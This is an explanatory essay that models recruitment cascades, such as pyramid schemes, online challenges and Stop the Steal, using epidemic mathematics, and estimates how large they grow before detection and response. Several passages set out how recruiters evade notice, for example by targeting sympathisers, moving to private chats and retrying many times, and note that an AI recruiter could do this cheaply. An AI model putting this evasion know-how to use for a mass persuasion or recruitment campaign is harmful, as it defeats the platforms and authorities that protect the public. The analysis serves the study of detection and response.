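# Recruitment Cascades and the Speed of Detection and Response

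## What a recruitment cascade is and what can stop it

A recruitment cascade is growth in which recruits bring in more recruits. Pyramid schemes grow this way because each participant makes money by signing up others. So do chain letters, online dares that end with a nomination, and some political movements. New members arrive in proportion to the number already there, so a small group can become a large one within weeks without its founders working any harder. Growth also makes the group visible. Platforms remove its accounts, journalists write about it, authorities warn people off, and people it has harmed or alarmed turn against it. How large a cascade becomes depends largely on whether recruitment or this response is faster.

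### From one conversation to a campaign

Research on persuasion by AI systems mostly measures one conversation at a time. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a chat of about seven minutes with an AI model made British adults 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Estimating the size of a campaign from such a figure requires an assumption about how many people will have the conversation.

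The simplest assumption is that votes gained rise in proportion to adverts shown. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) worked through this case in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran an advert on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a chat with a political chatbot, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, at roughly five percentage points of lasting persuasion each, about 57,000 votes. Across three ways of finding people to talk to, they estimated a cost of $48 to $74 a vote. The chatbots ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the persuasion figures are probably out of date, but twice the adverts would still buy twice the votes. The hard part is getting people into the conversation, which Hackenburg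 and colleagues also suspect is the bottleneck.

This calculation assumes that a persuaded voter persuades nobody else. If persuaded people also recruited, they would reach some people at no cost to the campaign. Growth would then depend on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new recruits that one recruit brings in. Epidemiologists use the same number for infections, as *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains. When R is below 1, every chain of recruits shrinks and ends, and the campaign's total is the number of people it reached directly multiplied by 1/(1 − R). If R is 0.8, the total is five times the number reached directly. (This is the sum of a geometric series, applied here as an illustration; Chen and colleagues did not include it.) When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and something other than the organisers' effort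 has to end the growth.

Two campaigns with unusually good records came close to that factor of five. In 2009 DARPA, the American military's research agency, challenged teams to locate ten red balloons placed around the United States. The winning team, from MIT, paid whoever found a balloon, paid half as much to the person who had recruited the finder, half of that to that person's recruiter, and so on up the chain. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) reports that the team signed up almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours, in 845 separate trees of recruitment. The other campaign was the Save Darfur group on Facebook. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) reports that 224,653 of its 1,174,612 members had joined on their own. Simple division gives about 5.2 members for every self-starter in both campaigns.

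A finished tree of n people contains n − 1 recruits, so the average number of recruits per person is below 1 in any finished cascade, however fast it grew at first. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that R was 0.8 throughout.

### Generation time, growth rate and doubling time

Suppose one person starts a cascade with R = 2, and everyone recruits exactly one week after joining. That interval is the generation time, G. Two people join in the first week, four in the second, and 1,024 in the tenth, for a total of 2,047 including the first person. A lone organiser who signs up two people a week, none of whom recruits, has 20 recruits after ten weeks.

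The doubling time, D, is one week in this example, and the growth rate, r, is ln 2 / D, or about 0.69 per week. One cannot infer the speed of growth from R without also knowing G. The cascade has 63 members after ten weeks, instead of 2,047, if R is still 2 but generations are two weeks apart. It has 171 by then if generations are weekly and R is 1.5. Real recruiters do not act on a fixed day, and the exact link between R and r depends on how their generation times vary, as *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains.

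### Recruiting, persuading and spreading content

A recruit here is someone who joins in order to do something, which is a stricter test than agreement. An AI system's ability to change minds may be a poor guide to its ability to recruit. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. They found no correlation between how far a combination shifted opinion on a petition and how many signatures it produced (r = 0.05, where r is the correlation coefficient, not a growth rate). With only 15 data points, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but a second study of eight persuasion strategies also found none. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

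Joining is a weak sign that someone will do anything further. Among the Save Darfur members whom Lewis and colleagues could follow for long enough, 72% recruited nobody and 99.76% never gave money. Paying people to recruit does not remove the problem. *Measuring and Predicting Speed of Social Mobilization* (2013) describes a later contest modelled on the balloon hunt, in which only 152 of 1,089 participants recruited anyone.

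Much of the evidence on how things spread online is about content, such as posts, links and videos, rather than recruits or opinions. Passing on a post takes one click, and an account with millions of followers can reach an enormous audience in a single step. On Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, more popular posts had slightly longer chains of reposting up to about 3,000 reposts, after which the chains got shorter. The most popular posts owed more to promotion by celebrities and organisations than to person-to-person sharing, according to *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020). A post's reach is therefore a poor stand-in for R. Content may well carry an invitation to its audience, but the speed at which it spreads probably overstates how fast people can be brought to act.

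### Three ways for a cascade to end

Many cascades die out by themselves because, even with R above 1, the first few people may happen to recruit nobody. In *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion*, Kucharski (2016) fitted an epidemic model to four online games played in Britain in 2014–15, the best known being the ice bucket challenge, in which players nominated others to take part. He estimated R at 1.9 to 2.5 and generation times at one to two days, and calculated that only 48 to 60% of starting players would set off a large outbreak. That range fits a model in which players differ widely in how many people they recruit. The paper names a Poisson distribution, which assumes less variation between players and would give roughly 77 to 89% for the same values of R.

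Early failure protects the public much less against someone who can try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand. An AI system that can hold many conversations at once could make that many attempts with little effort.

Other cascades reach saturation, meaning they run out of people willing to join. The standard illustration comes from *Pyramid Schemes* (2013), an investor notice from the SEC, the American securities regulator. If every participant must recruit six more, the eleventh level needs about 363 million people, more than the US population, and the thirteenth needs more than the world population. Real pools of willing people are far smaller, and nobody knows their size in advance. In the simplest model, R is proportional to the share of the pool that remains, so a cascade that begins at R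 = 2 stops accelerating once half the pool has joined.

In Kucharski's fits, R dropped below 1 within a week or two of each game's start. This is weaker evidence for saturation than it looks, because a shrinking pool of players is the only thing in his model that can end a game. Polyakov (2018), in *Termination of the ice bucket challenge*, instead proposes that participants vary in their capacity to recruit and that the chains broke well before the possible players ran out. A cascade that stopped this way could start again with new recruiters, which it could not do if it had used up its pool.

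The remaining possibility is that somebody stops the cascade while willing people are still available. To do this, they must push R below 1 or remove members faster than recruits replace them.

### The course of a response

In every response, a signal reaches someone, who has to recognise what it means. Someone then decides what to do and does it, and the action takes time to have an effect. Detection is when a signal first reaches someone who can act or alert those who can. The response delay, L, runs from detection to an action that lowers growth.

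Public health agencies time themselves this way, though for a kind of event they already know how to recognize. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* describes the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to put early measures in place. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviews events in five countries, where the median times were six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for early response. Only a minority of the events met all the targets.

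Facebook had no such advantage with Stop the Steal, the movement that disputed Donald Trump's defeat in the American election of 3 November 2020. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that supporters gathered on the platform within hours of the polls closing, while employees looked on with concern. Facebook detected the movement almost immediately. According to its internal report, which BuzzFeed News published in full, staff flagged the first group for hate and incitement on election night, disabled it, and opened an investigation as replacements appeared.

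Reviewers took about nine weeks to recognise that the groups formed one movement, and did so only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Until then, they had judged each group separately and removed it only once it passed a threshold of violations. Deciding what to do was also hard because few policies covered attempts to delegitimise an election. Facebook's rules on coordination dealt with fake accounts, but most of the organisers were real people. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* also identifies this mismatch as a reason the company failed to act early.

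### Who acts, and what the action changes

Four kinds of response recur, and they differ in who acts and in whether they affect the cascade's current members, the rate at which members recruit, or the pool of people willing to join.

| Response | Who acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown | A platform, host or authority | Members: it removes accounts, groups or websites, along with the recruiting they would have done |
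| Press exposure | Journalists | Chiefly what other people do: it alerts platforms and authorities and informs possible recruits, though it can also advertise the group |
| Warning | A regulator, platform, bank or charity | The pool: some people who would have said yes now say no |
| Backlash | Opponents, relatives, former members, the wider public | The recruiting rate and the pool: members leave or stop inviting, and joining carries a social cost |

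The ten-week example, which uses illustrative figures rather than published results, shows why the choice of target matters. A takedown that removes 90% of the 2,047 members leaves about 205. If they keep recruiting as before, the cascade regains its old size in a little over three weeks, a process called regrowth. Cutting R from 2 to 0.5 removes nobody, but the 1,024 newest recruits then bring in only about 1,024 more people before the chain ends. A warning that deters three quarters of the pool has the same effect, provided that recruiters do not make up for the refusals by asking more people. The investor-education page *Pyramid Schemes* takes this approach by telling readers to be wary of any scheme whose commissions do not come from sales to outsiders.

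Facebook tried to lower the recruiting rate directly. It had already capped group invitations at 100 per person per day, and during the growth of Stop the Steal it added a limit of 30 an hour for certain users and new groups. Its staff concluded that the limits had helped somewhat but that the groups had still grown substantially. Caps at that level constrain only the heaviest inviters, because 82% of the people who sent invitations invited fewer than ten others. A third of new members joined without any invitation.

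### Why size at the moment of action matters

Nearly every cascade eventually stops, so learning that one has stopped means little. In the example, an effective action ends the cascade at 63 people if it comes after five weeks and at 2,047 if it comes after ten, but both count as successes if the only test is whether growth stopped. About half of all members joined within the last doubling time, and the action cannot undo what they had already done. MIT's balloon hunters recruited for a day and a half and then finished their task in under nine hours, so a response that took three days would have been too late to prevent anything.

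Facebook's later experience with Patriot Party, a movement that grew partly out of Stop the Steal, gives some support to acting early. Patriot Party never became as large. Facebook's staff largely credited the lessons they had learned from Stop the Steal, which let them restrict the groups that people flocked to after a removal. But that is the company's judgement of its own work, and the movement had other weaknesses. Its slogan had not caught on among less engaged users, and only 1.1% of the members of the Stop the Steal groups that Facebook acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against.

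A delay in days is hard to judge without knowing the cascade's doubling time. Dividing the delay, L, by the doubling time, D, gives the delay in doublings, which is how many times the cascade doubles before anyone acts. In a two-week delay, a cascade grows fourfold if it doubles every week and 128-fold if it doubles every two days.

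## How fast recruits can bring in more recruits

A cascade's doubling time depends on how many people each recruit brings in and how soon. Demographers use a formula that combines the two for births, and epidemiologists use it for infections. It works equally well for recruits.

### From R to a growth rate

Let j(t) be the number of people who join on day t. Each recruit brings in R others in total, and g(τ) is the share of that recruiting that happens τ days after the recruit joined. To count the people who join today, one adds up today's recruits of everyone who joined on each earlier day:

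j(t) = R ∫ j(t − τ) g(τ) dτ

If the cascade grows exponentially at rate r, the number who joined τ days ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−rτ). Replacing j(t − τ) with j(t)e^(−rτ) and dividing both sides by j(t) leaves

1 = R ∫ e^(−rτ) g(τ) dτ

*How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) derives the equation this way for infections. Anyone who knows R and g can solve it for r. Late recruits add less to the growth rate than early ones because e^(−rτ) shrinks as τ grows.

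The equation becomes much simpler if everyone recruits exactly G days after joining. Then R = e^(rG), a shortcut that *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* applies to mosquito-borne viruses. Since D = ln 2 / r, the doubling time is

D = G × ln 2 / ln R

With R = 1.5 and G = 7 days, D is 7 × 0.693 / 0.405, or about 12 days. The table gives doubling times for other values, calculated from the same formula.

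| R | G = 1 day | G = 7 days | G = 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 days | 51 days | 204 days |
| 1.5 | 1.7 days | 12 days | 48 days |
| 2 | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days |
| 3 | 0.6 days | 4.4 days | 18 days |

Kucharski's estimates for online games, with R between 1.9 and 2.5 and generations of one to two days, imply doubling times of 18 hours to just over two days.

Halving G halves the doubling time, whatever R is. If recruits in the 12-day example began inviting friends after three and a half days instead of seven, the cascade would double every six days. To get the same result from persuasion alone, the organisers would have to square R, from 1.5 to 2.25. In twelve weeks, the slower cascade would grow about 130-fold and the faster one about 17,000-fold. An AI recruiter that replied at any hour might shorten G.

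Real recruiters vary in how long they take, and this variation speeds up growth. Wallinga and Lipsitch prove that, for a given R and a given average interval, growth is slowest when all the intervals are equal. If half of all recruiting happens one day after joining and half after 13 days, the average is still seven days, but the doubling time falls from 12 days to just under ten. The early recruits soon start recruiting others, which more than makes up for the delay in recruiting the late ones.

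These intervals are hard to measure accurately in a real cascade. When several members try to recruit the same person, only the quickest succeeds, so the recorded intervals get shorter as more of the community is recruited. *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (2007) proves this for epidemics. An analyst who put the shortened intervals into the formula would mistake the effect of this competition for faster recruitment. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* also warns that observed intervals differ from those the formula requires. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* shows that when a population consists of groups that mix unevenly, the growth rate also depends on who meets whom.

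### Why most cascades die early

The formula describes a cascade that has survived its first few recruits, and many do not. Let q be the chance that a cascade started by one person dies out. It dies if that person recruits nobody. It also dies if they recruit one person whose own chain dies, which has probability q, or two people whose chains both die, which has probability q², and so on. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of recruiting nobody, one person and two people, then

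q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021) use this equation in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* to work out how many imported infections will start an outbreak. If R is 1.5 and the number each person recruits varies only by chance (the Poisson case), q is about 42%.

People also differ in how inclined and able they are to recruit. Stop the Steal, for example, had super-inviters who each brought in hundreds of others. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* sets out the usual model, in which everyone has their own expected number of recruits and a parameter, k, measures how similar those numbers are. A low k means that a few people do most of the recruiting. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) puts k at about 0.1 for COVID-19, which suggests that roughly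 10% of infected people caused 80% of onward infections.

If recruiting were that uneven, a cascade with R = 1.5 would die out about 93% of the time, because 76% of people would recruit nobody. These figures are calculated from the model using a virus's k, since nobody seems to have measured k for recruitment. The comparison is plausible, though, because 72% of Save Darfur members recruited nobody.

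Someone who can keep trying will probably still succeed. If each attempt has a 93% chance of failing and the attempts are independent, the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is about one in a thousand.

Cascades that survive tend to have been lucky at the start, so they grow faster at first than they will later. Czuppon and colleagues calculate that a surviving outbreak initially spreads at 1 + q times its long-run rate. With R = 1.5 and q = 0.42, R would at first appear to be 2.1. An estimate of R from the first days of a cascade that has already attracted attention will therefore probably be too high.

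Unevenness also allows an occasional large cascade when R is below 1, as noted in *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*. An email marketing campaign provides a clear example.

### What recruiters have achieved in practice

Iribarren and Moro (2007), in *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks*, followed a campaign in eleven European countries that rewarded newsletter subscribers for getting friends and colleagues to subscribe. Participants sent their recommendations through a system that recorded every step. Online advertising prompted 7,153 people to start chains, and the message reached 31,183. Only 8.79% of those who received a recommendation passed it on, to an average of 2.96 people each, so each recipient sent it to an average of 0.26 others (R = 0.26).

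The average chain reached 4.34 people, within about 1% of what the researchers' model predicted, but one chain in Spain reached 122. If the number of recommendations each forwarder sent had varied only by chance, a chain that large would have appeared about once in every trillion starts. Such chains were possible because about 2% of people sent more than ten recommendations.

Iribarren and Moro also found that in groups of countries where a larger share of recipients forwarded the message, each forwarder sent it to more friends. A more attractive offer would therefore raise R both by increasing the share who forward it and by increasing the number of friends each forwarder writes to. They estimated that R would reach 1 once 19% of recipients forwarded the message. If each forwarder had still written to only 2.96 people, the share needed would have been 34%. The 19% figure is an extrapolation,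 since the share ranged only from 7% to 11% across the groups.

Recruits to MIT's team in the balloon hunt brought in far more people than those in the email campaign did. Pickard and colleagues put the average at 0.80 recruits per person. Excluding people who signed up alone and recruited nobody, the average was 0.93, and 44% of participants recruited someone. The team's largest tree had 602 people and its deepest had 14 levels, while the email chains never went beyond eight levels in three months.

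Money was part of the reason, because recruiters shared in the reward and so each new member had good reason to recruit friends. A finder's $2,000 did not depend on how many people were above them in the chain, so new members had nothing to gain from signing up separately. The contest also had a deadline, and sign-ups came in two daytime bursts on the Friday and Saturday before the launch. One contest is not enough to separate the effect of the payments from that of the deadline.

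Most things people share online bring in few new people. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced seven cases, including a charity campaign, a game, a paid phone service, and news stories and videos on Twitter. In every case, at least 73% of the people who started independently brought in nobody else. The average cascade had between 1.1 and 1.4 people, which works out to 0.1 to 0.3 recruits per participant. Only 1 to 6% of participants were more than one step away from somebody who had started independently. In four of the seven cases, the researchers inferred who had influenced whom from the order in which connected people joined, so even these low recruitment figures may be too high.

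Some surveys of hard-to-reach groups are an exception. They pay each respondent to recruit the next ones, and the chains routinely run for many generations, usually until the organisers stop them. R, the average number of new recruits each recruit brings in, can evidently stay above 1 for a long time when recruiting pays well enough and the task is small.

Because large cascades are so rare, a study needs an enormous sample to find any. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, examined about a billion cases of someone posting a link on Twitter. About one in a thousand became moderately popular, and about one in a million became a viral hit. As on Weibo, even the hits usually owed most of their size to one account with a huge audience. Posting a link takes less commitment than joining a group, so large cascades may be even rarer in recruitment.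 On the other hand, the posts were a cross-section of everything people shared, and probably few of the people posting were trying hard to start a cascade.

People seem much more likely to join a cascade when a friend asks them to than when they happen to see a post. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) compares 98 Facebook cascades, which averaged roughly a million participants or more in every category. It took about six exposures to produce one new participant when participants nominated friends to go next, and between 79 and 160 when people simply copied what they saw. Personal requests appear to have been at least ten times as effective per exposure, but only five of the 98 cascades used nomination, and we can't tell from a sample of successful cascades how often nomination fails.

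### What slows recruitment

People can pass on a virus without deciding to, but a recruiter has to make an effort, choose whom to ask and find the time, as *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011) notes. In the email campaign, the time people took to forward the message varied widely. Forwarders waited 1.5 days on average, and one took 69 days, but the curve that Iribarren and Moro fitted implies that half of them took no more than about four hours.

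When R is below 1, such long waits prolong the cascade because its slowest members keep it going. The researchers calculated that a campaign with 10,000 starters would take about a year to die out, compared with 17 days under the waiting times that simple epidemic models assume. When R is above 1, growth depends mainly on the quick responders. With R = 2 and the waiting times from the email campaign, membership would double about every five hours, compared with about once a day in the simple model with the same average wait. A few very slow recruiters therefore do little to slow a growing cascade, but growth does slow when the typical recruiter takes longer.

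Recruits can also run out of friends to ask. A new recruit often shares friends with the person who recruited them, who may have asked those friends already. If a third of the people whom a recruit would have brought in have already joined or refused, an R of 1.5 falls to 1 and growth stops, even if almost no one in the wider population has been asked. The email campaign never reached that point. So few people forwarded the message that the chains rarely had a chance to cross, and fewer than one in 200 pairs of people linked to the same participant were also linked to each other, compared with about one in five in ordinary email networks.

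Causes that demand a lot of their members usually grow slowly. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity grew by about 40% a decade. At that rate, its membership doubled about every 20 years, around 600 times as long as the 12 days in the example above. Stark based the rate on rough guesses of the number of Christians at the beginning and end of the period, not on records of conversions, so it is an average over several centuries that could hide bursts and setbacks. It also reflects births and deaths as well as conversions. If a convert took five years to bring in the next, and births and deaths cancelled out, R would need to be only about 1.18 to produce this growth.

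Some people will not join until several of their contacts have. *The Dynamics of Viral Marketing* (2007), by Leskovec, Adamic and Huberman, describes a model by the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy in which a person's chance of adopting a product depends on more than one contact having adopted it. Such a cascade does better in a close-knit group, where the same person hears from several members, than when its members are scattered among people who don't know each other.

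In simulations reported in *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026), most runs ended quickly after reaching a small part of the network, while a minority spread to much of it. Runs that started among well-connected people in the network's core were much more likely to spread widely.

### Growth faster than exponential

Needing contact with several members before joining slows a small cascade but can make a larger one accelerate. Suppose that people mix at random and join only after meeting two members. While membership, N, is a small share of the population, the chance of meeting two members, and therefore the rate at which people join, is roughly proportional to N² rather than N. R therefore rises as the group grows.

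Social proof, the tendency to take a group's size as a reason to join it, could have a milder effect of the same kind. A general equation covers both cases:

dN/dt = aN^(1+ε)

Here a is a constant, and ε measures how strongly size helps recruitment. Growth is exponential if ε = 0, and the two-contact example corresponds to ε = 1. For any ε above zero, a group that starts with N₀ members has

N(t) = N₀ / (1 − εaN₀^ε t)^(1/ε)

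and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Even a small ε can make a group grow much larger than an exponential forecast would predict. For example, a group of 100 people might grow at first by 5.8% a day, the rate that gives a 12-day doubling time under exponential growth. With ε = 0.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. The group passes 100,000 members after about 87 days, while a forecast based on 12-day doublings would put it at about 15,000.

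According to the same equation, the group would include everyone on Earth by day 145 and become infinite on day 173, so the equation must fail well before then. The number of willing people is limited, and so is the number of people a recruiter can talk to in a day. Generation times also cannot shrink to zero, because a recruit needs time to decide and to ask others.

Each additional example of social proof also seems to have less effect. *Social Influence in the Concurrent Diffusion of Information and Behaviors* (2015) examines 10,000 Twitter users who took the ice bucket challenge, 96.4% of whom did so after someone they followed had taken it. That figure is weak evidence of influence, since by the height of the craze most users probably followed someone who had taken part. The chance of taking part did rise with the number of such contacts, but each additional one made less difference.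 If recruitment works the same way, ε would fall towards zero as people came to know more members.

R may also rise for reasons unrelated to size. In the email campaign, people referred by a friend sent more recommendations (2.96 on average) than people who had started from an advert (2.51). *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011) reports that forwarders became steadily more active further down the chains. One plausible explanation is that people passed the message to friends who were more interested than they were. Those chains still died out because R started so far below 1.

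A steepening membership curve does not prove that recruits are bringing in others faster, because press coverage or a celebrity's post can also bring in thousands of people at once. Goel, Anderson and colleagues note that marketing and mass media can produce the same S-shaped curve as person-to-person spread. To distinguish between these causes, an investigator needs to know who invited each new member.

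## How large a cascade is when it is first noticed

The larger a cascade is when someone first notices it, the larger it will be by the time anyone acts. It may be discovered through a member's activity, in which case speed matters a great deal, or through a report from someone who turned down an invitation, in which case speed hardly matters.

### Detection through members

Suppose that each member has the same small chance per day, δ, of giving the cascade away, perhaps by posting something that a moderator reads or by boasting to a worried relative. With N members, the daily chance is about δN, so it rises as fast as the membership does. If membership grows smoothly from one founder, N = e^(rt), and the chance that nobody has noticed by time t is

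exp(−δ ∫₀ᵗ e^(rs) ds) = exp(−δ(N − 1)/r)

The number of members other than the founder at detection therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean r/δ, and the mean size is 1 + r/δ. (This derivation and the figures below are illustrations, not published results.)

The table takes δ to be 0.001, a chance of one in a thousand per member per day.

| | Doubles every 7 days | Doubles every day |
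|---|---|---|
| Mean size at detection | 100 | 690 |
| Median size at detection | 70 | 480 |
| Size exceeded one time in 20 | 300 | 2,080 |
| Median time to detection | 43 days | 9 days |

People notice the faster cascade about five weeks sooner, but it is seven times as large when noticed as the slower one is. Detection takes an average of 1,000 member-days (one member active for one day) at any speed. A slow cascade accumulates these over many weeks while it is still small, whereas a fast one accumulates most of them in the last day or two before detection, when it has hundreds of members.

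### The geometric distribution

A smooth curve leaves out luck, which matters when a cascade has only a few members. Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, worked out the random version for infections, with farm and hospital outbreaks among their examples. They showed that the number of infectious individuals at first detection follows a geometric distribution, like the number of times one must toss a biased coin to get the first head. Applied to recruitment, the chance that a cascade has n active members when someone first notices it is

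c(1 − c)^(n−1), where c = δ / (δ + (1 − π)λ)

Here λ is the rate at which an active member recruits, and π is the chance that a cascade with one member dies out before anyone notices it. The formula describes only the cascades that somebody notices, and their average size is 1/c. If members never leave, π is zero and λ equals r, so the average is 1 + r/δ, the same as for the smooth curve. Allowing for randomness also makes little difference to the median times in the table, which become 46 days and just over nine days.

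When members leave, the number of active members at detection understates how many people have joined the cascade. Suppose members stay active for ten days on average and the cascade still doubles every week. The formula then gives about 100 active members at detection, but about 200 people will have joined by then.

Trapman and Bootsma assume that the population is large and mixes at random, and that all active members recruit at the same constant rate and risk detection at another constant rate. Members may stay active for any length of time, as long as one member's stay does not affect another's. Real recruitment breaks some of these assumptions, because super-inviters recruit far faster than other members and most recruits need time before they start recruiting. Trapman and Bootsma's simulations suggest that such a delay can disrupt the geometric pattern.

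Their intuitive proof covers the case in which a member's chance of leaving on any given day doesn't depend on how long they have belonged. A group of 100 recruits members, loses members and risks detection at 100 times the rate of one person. Since all three rates increase by the same factor, the order of events is the same as if only one member were active at a time. One can therefore picture the members as customers in a queue, with a single server who always turns to the latest arrival, and detection as a bell that may ring at any moment.

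Customers who leave before the bell rings do not affect the final count, so we can ignore them. While the server is with the first customer, the next event that matters is either the bell or the arrival of someone who will still be there when it rings. If the bell rings first, the count is one. If such a customer arrives first, the newcomer is now in the position the first customer was in, and the same calculation starts again with the count one higher. The odds are the same every time, so the count has a geometric distribution.

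Trapman and Bootsma had no such intuition for other kinds of stays when they published. Lambert and Trapman (2011) supplied one in *Splitting trees stopped when the first clock rings and Vervaat's transformation* by tracing a population's whole family tree as a single path. The path returns to the present once for each living member, and the stretches between returns are independent and have the same distribution, so each additional member multiplies the probability of a population that size by the same factor. They also proved that how long each current member has belonged is independent of the number of members. If investigators already know a cascade's growth and detection rates, learning that the members they have found all joined last week does not help them estimate how many others there are.

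Sizes at detection also cannot show how fast a cascade grows. Trapman and Bootsma point out that the geometric distribution has only one parameter, so data on size alone cannot separate the growth rate from the detection rate. An average of 100 members fits weekly doubling with δ at 0.001 and daily doubling with δ at 0.007 equally well. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other data, such as the date the first member began recruiting.

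### When people who refuse report the approach

Recruiters have to approach people, and most of those people will probably say no. Let p be the chance that an approach succeeds, and let q now stand for the chance that someone who refuses reports it. An approach produces a recruit with probability p and a report with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise it produces a silent refusal, which adds to neither count. The mean number of recruits before the first report is therefore

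p / ((1 − p)q)

This formula is also derived here for illustration. If 2% of approaches succeed and one in a thousand people who refuse reports the approach, recruiters make about 1,000 approaches and gain about 20 recruits before the first report. The doubling time does not appear in the formula because making approaches ten times as fast produces both recruits and reports ten times as fast.

Both kinds of detection can operate at once. Adding refusers' reports to the earlier example cuts the mean number of recruits at the first signal from 99 to 17 for the cascade that doubles weekly, and from 693 to 20 for the one that doubles daily. With refusers reporting at this rate, the mean does not rise above about 20, however fast the cascade grows.

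More persuasive recruiters can make a cascade larger before it is first reported. If 4% of approaches succeed instead of 2%, the mean number of recruits before the first report rises from about 20 to about 42, because for each person who joins, there are fewer who refuse and might report the approach.

Speed matters again if refusers take time to report. Czuppon and colleagues faced a similar delay when they estimated the origin of the Alpha variant of the coronavirus. They assumed that the British authorities detected a quarter of infections and sequenced 4.2% of those, which implies an average of about 95 infections up to and including the first one sequenced. They also assumed an average of seven days between infection and sampling. With their R of 1.5, the outbreak would have grown by about 70% in that week. A cascade would likewise have an extra week to grow if a refuser thought it over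 for a week before reporting.

The result depends heavily on q, and the one in a thousand used above is assumed, not measured. If one refuser in a hundred reported, the first report would come after about two recruits, and if one in ten thousand did, after about 200. Reporting rates among fraud victims would be a poor estimate of q, because victims said yes. They have losses to recover, but may be too embarrassed to come forward. Someone who ignored a suspicious offer has lost nothing and may see no reason to spend half an hour on a form. Someone who turned down an extremist may be afraid of the recruiter, or may be an old friend who doesn't want him arrested. So q could easily differ tenfold between a scam and an extremist group, or between a platform with a report button and a private conversation.

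### What delays the first useful report

One report is often not enough to prompt an investigation. If the authorities need five, the mean number of recruits by then is five times as large, or about 100 in the example. The same rule applies to signals from members. Czuppon and colleagues note that the count up to the j-th detection follows a negative binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the sum of j geometric waits. Waiting for five signals increases the cascade's size much more than the time to detection, because a cascade grows fivefold in only about 2.3 doublings. All this assumes that one organization receives all five reports. If they are split among a bank, two police forces, a platform and a charity, each receives only one.

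Recruiters can also choose whom to approach. One who contacts only likely sympathisers might succeed with 20% of them instead of 2%. That alone raises the mean number of recruits before the first report from 20 to 250. If sympathisers who refuse are also half as likely to report, it rises to 500. Careful selection may slow recruitment, because suitable people take time to find, but it greatly reduces the expected number of reports per recruit.

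Moving to private channels mainly lowers δ. Fewer bystanders see what members write in a closed chat, and a platform can't search messages it can't read. If δ falls tenfold, the weekly-doubling cascade has about 990 members on average when someone notices it, instead of 100, and the median wait grows from 43 days to 66. Private channels do less to stop refusers from reporting, because refusers have already seen the invitation and can take a screenshot. But the report is harder to check if the screenshot is the only evidence its recipient can see. If a group recruits in public and then moves new members to a private chat, its invitations are still visible.

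The formulas also assume that people decide independently whether to report. People in the same community may all stay silent for the same reason, such as distrust of the police or loyalty to a recruiter they all know. Suppose that refusers in half of all communities report at a rate of 0.0019 and those in the other half at 0.0001. The average rate is still 0.001, but the mean number of recruits before the first report is now about 107, because the mean is about 200 in the communities that report less and about 11 in the others. A recruiter who tries several communities doesn't need to know in advance which ones report less, because the attempts that last longest will mostly be in those.

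### Leaks from people who keep secrets

Research on conspiracies provides a rough comparison for δ. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how long a group can keep a secret if any member may leak it in any year and one leak is enough to expose it. For groups of up to a few thousand, this is almost the same as the model above with a constant N.

Grimes estimated the leak rate from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM mass surveillance programme; the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misconduct at the FBI's forensic laboratory. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of having come out by the time it did, and he used large figures for the number of people involved to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. He estimated about 4 leaks per million people per year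 for the first two cases and 245 per million for the third. Using the lowest estimate, he calculated that a conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members and keep its chance of exposure over ten years below 5%.

Three cases are very little to go on, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, identifies several problems with them. All three secrets came out, so the sample leaves out secrets that people have kept, which raises the estimated leak rate. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his generous head counts outweighed it. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, but Robbins (2017) points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the same method would give a leak rate 100 times higher. The two biases work in opposite directions,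 and nobody knows which is larger.

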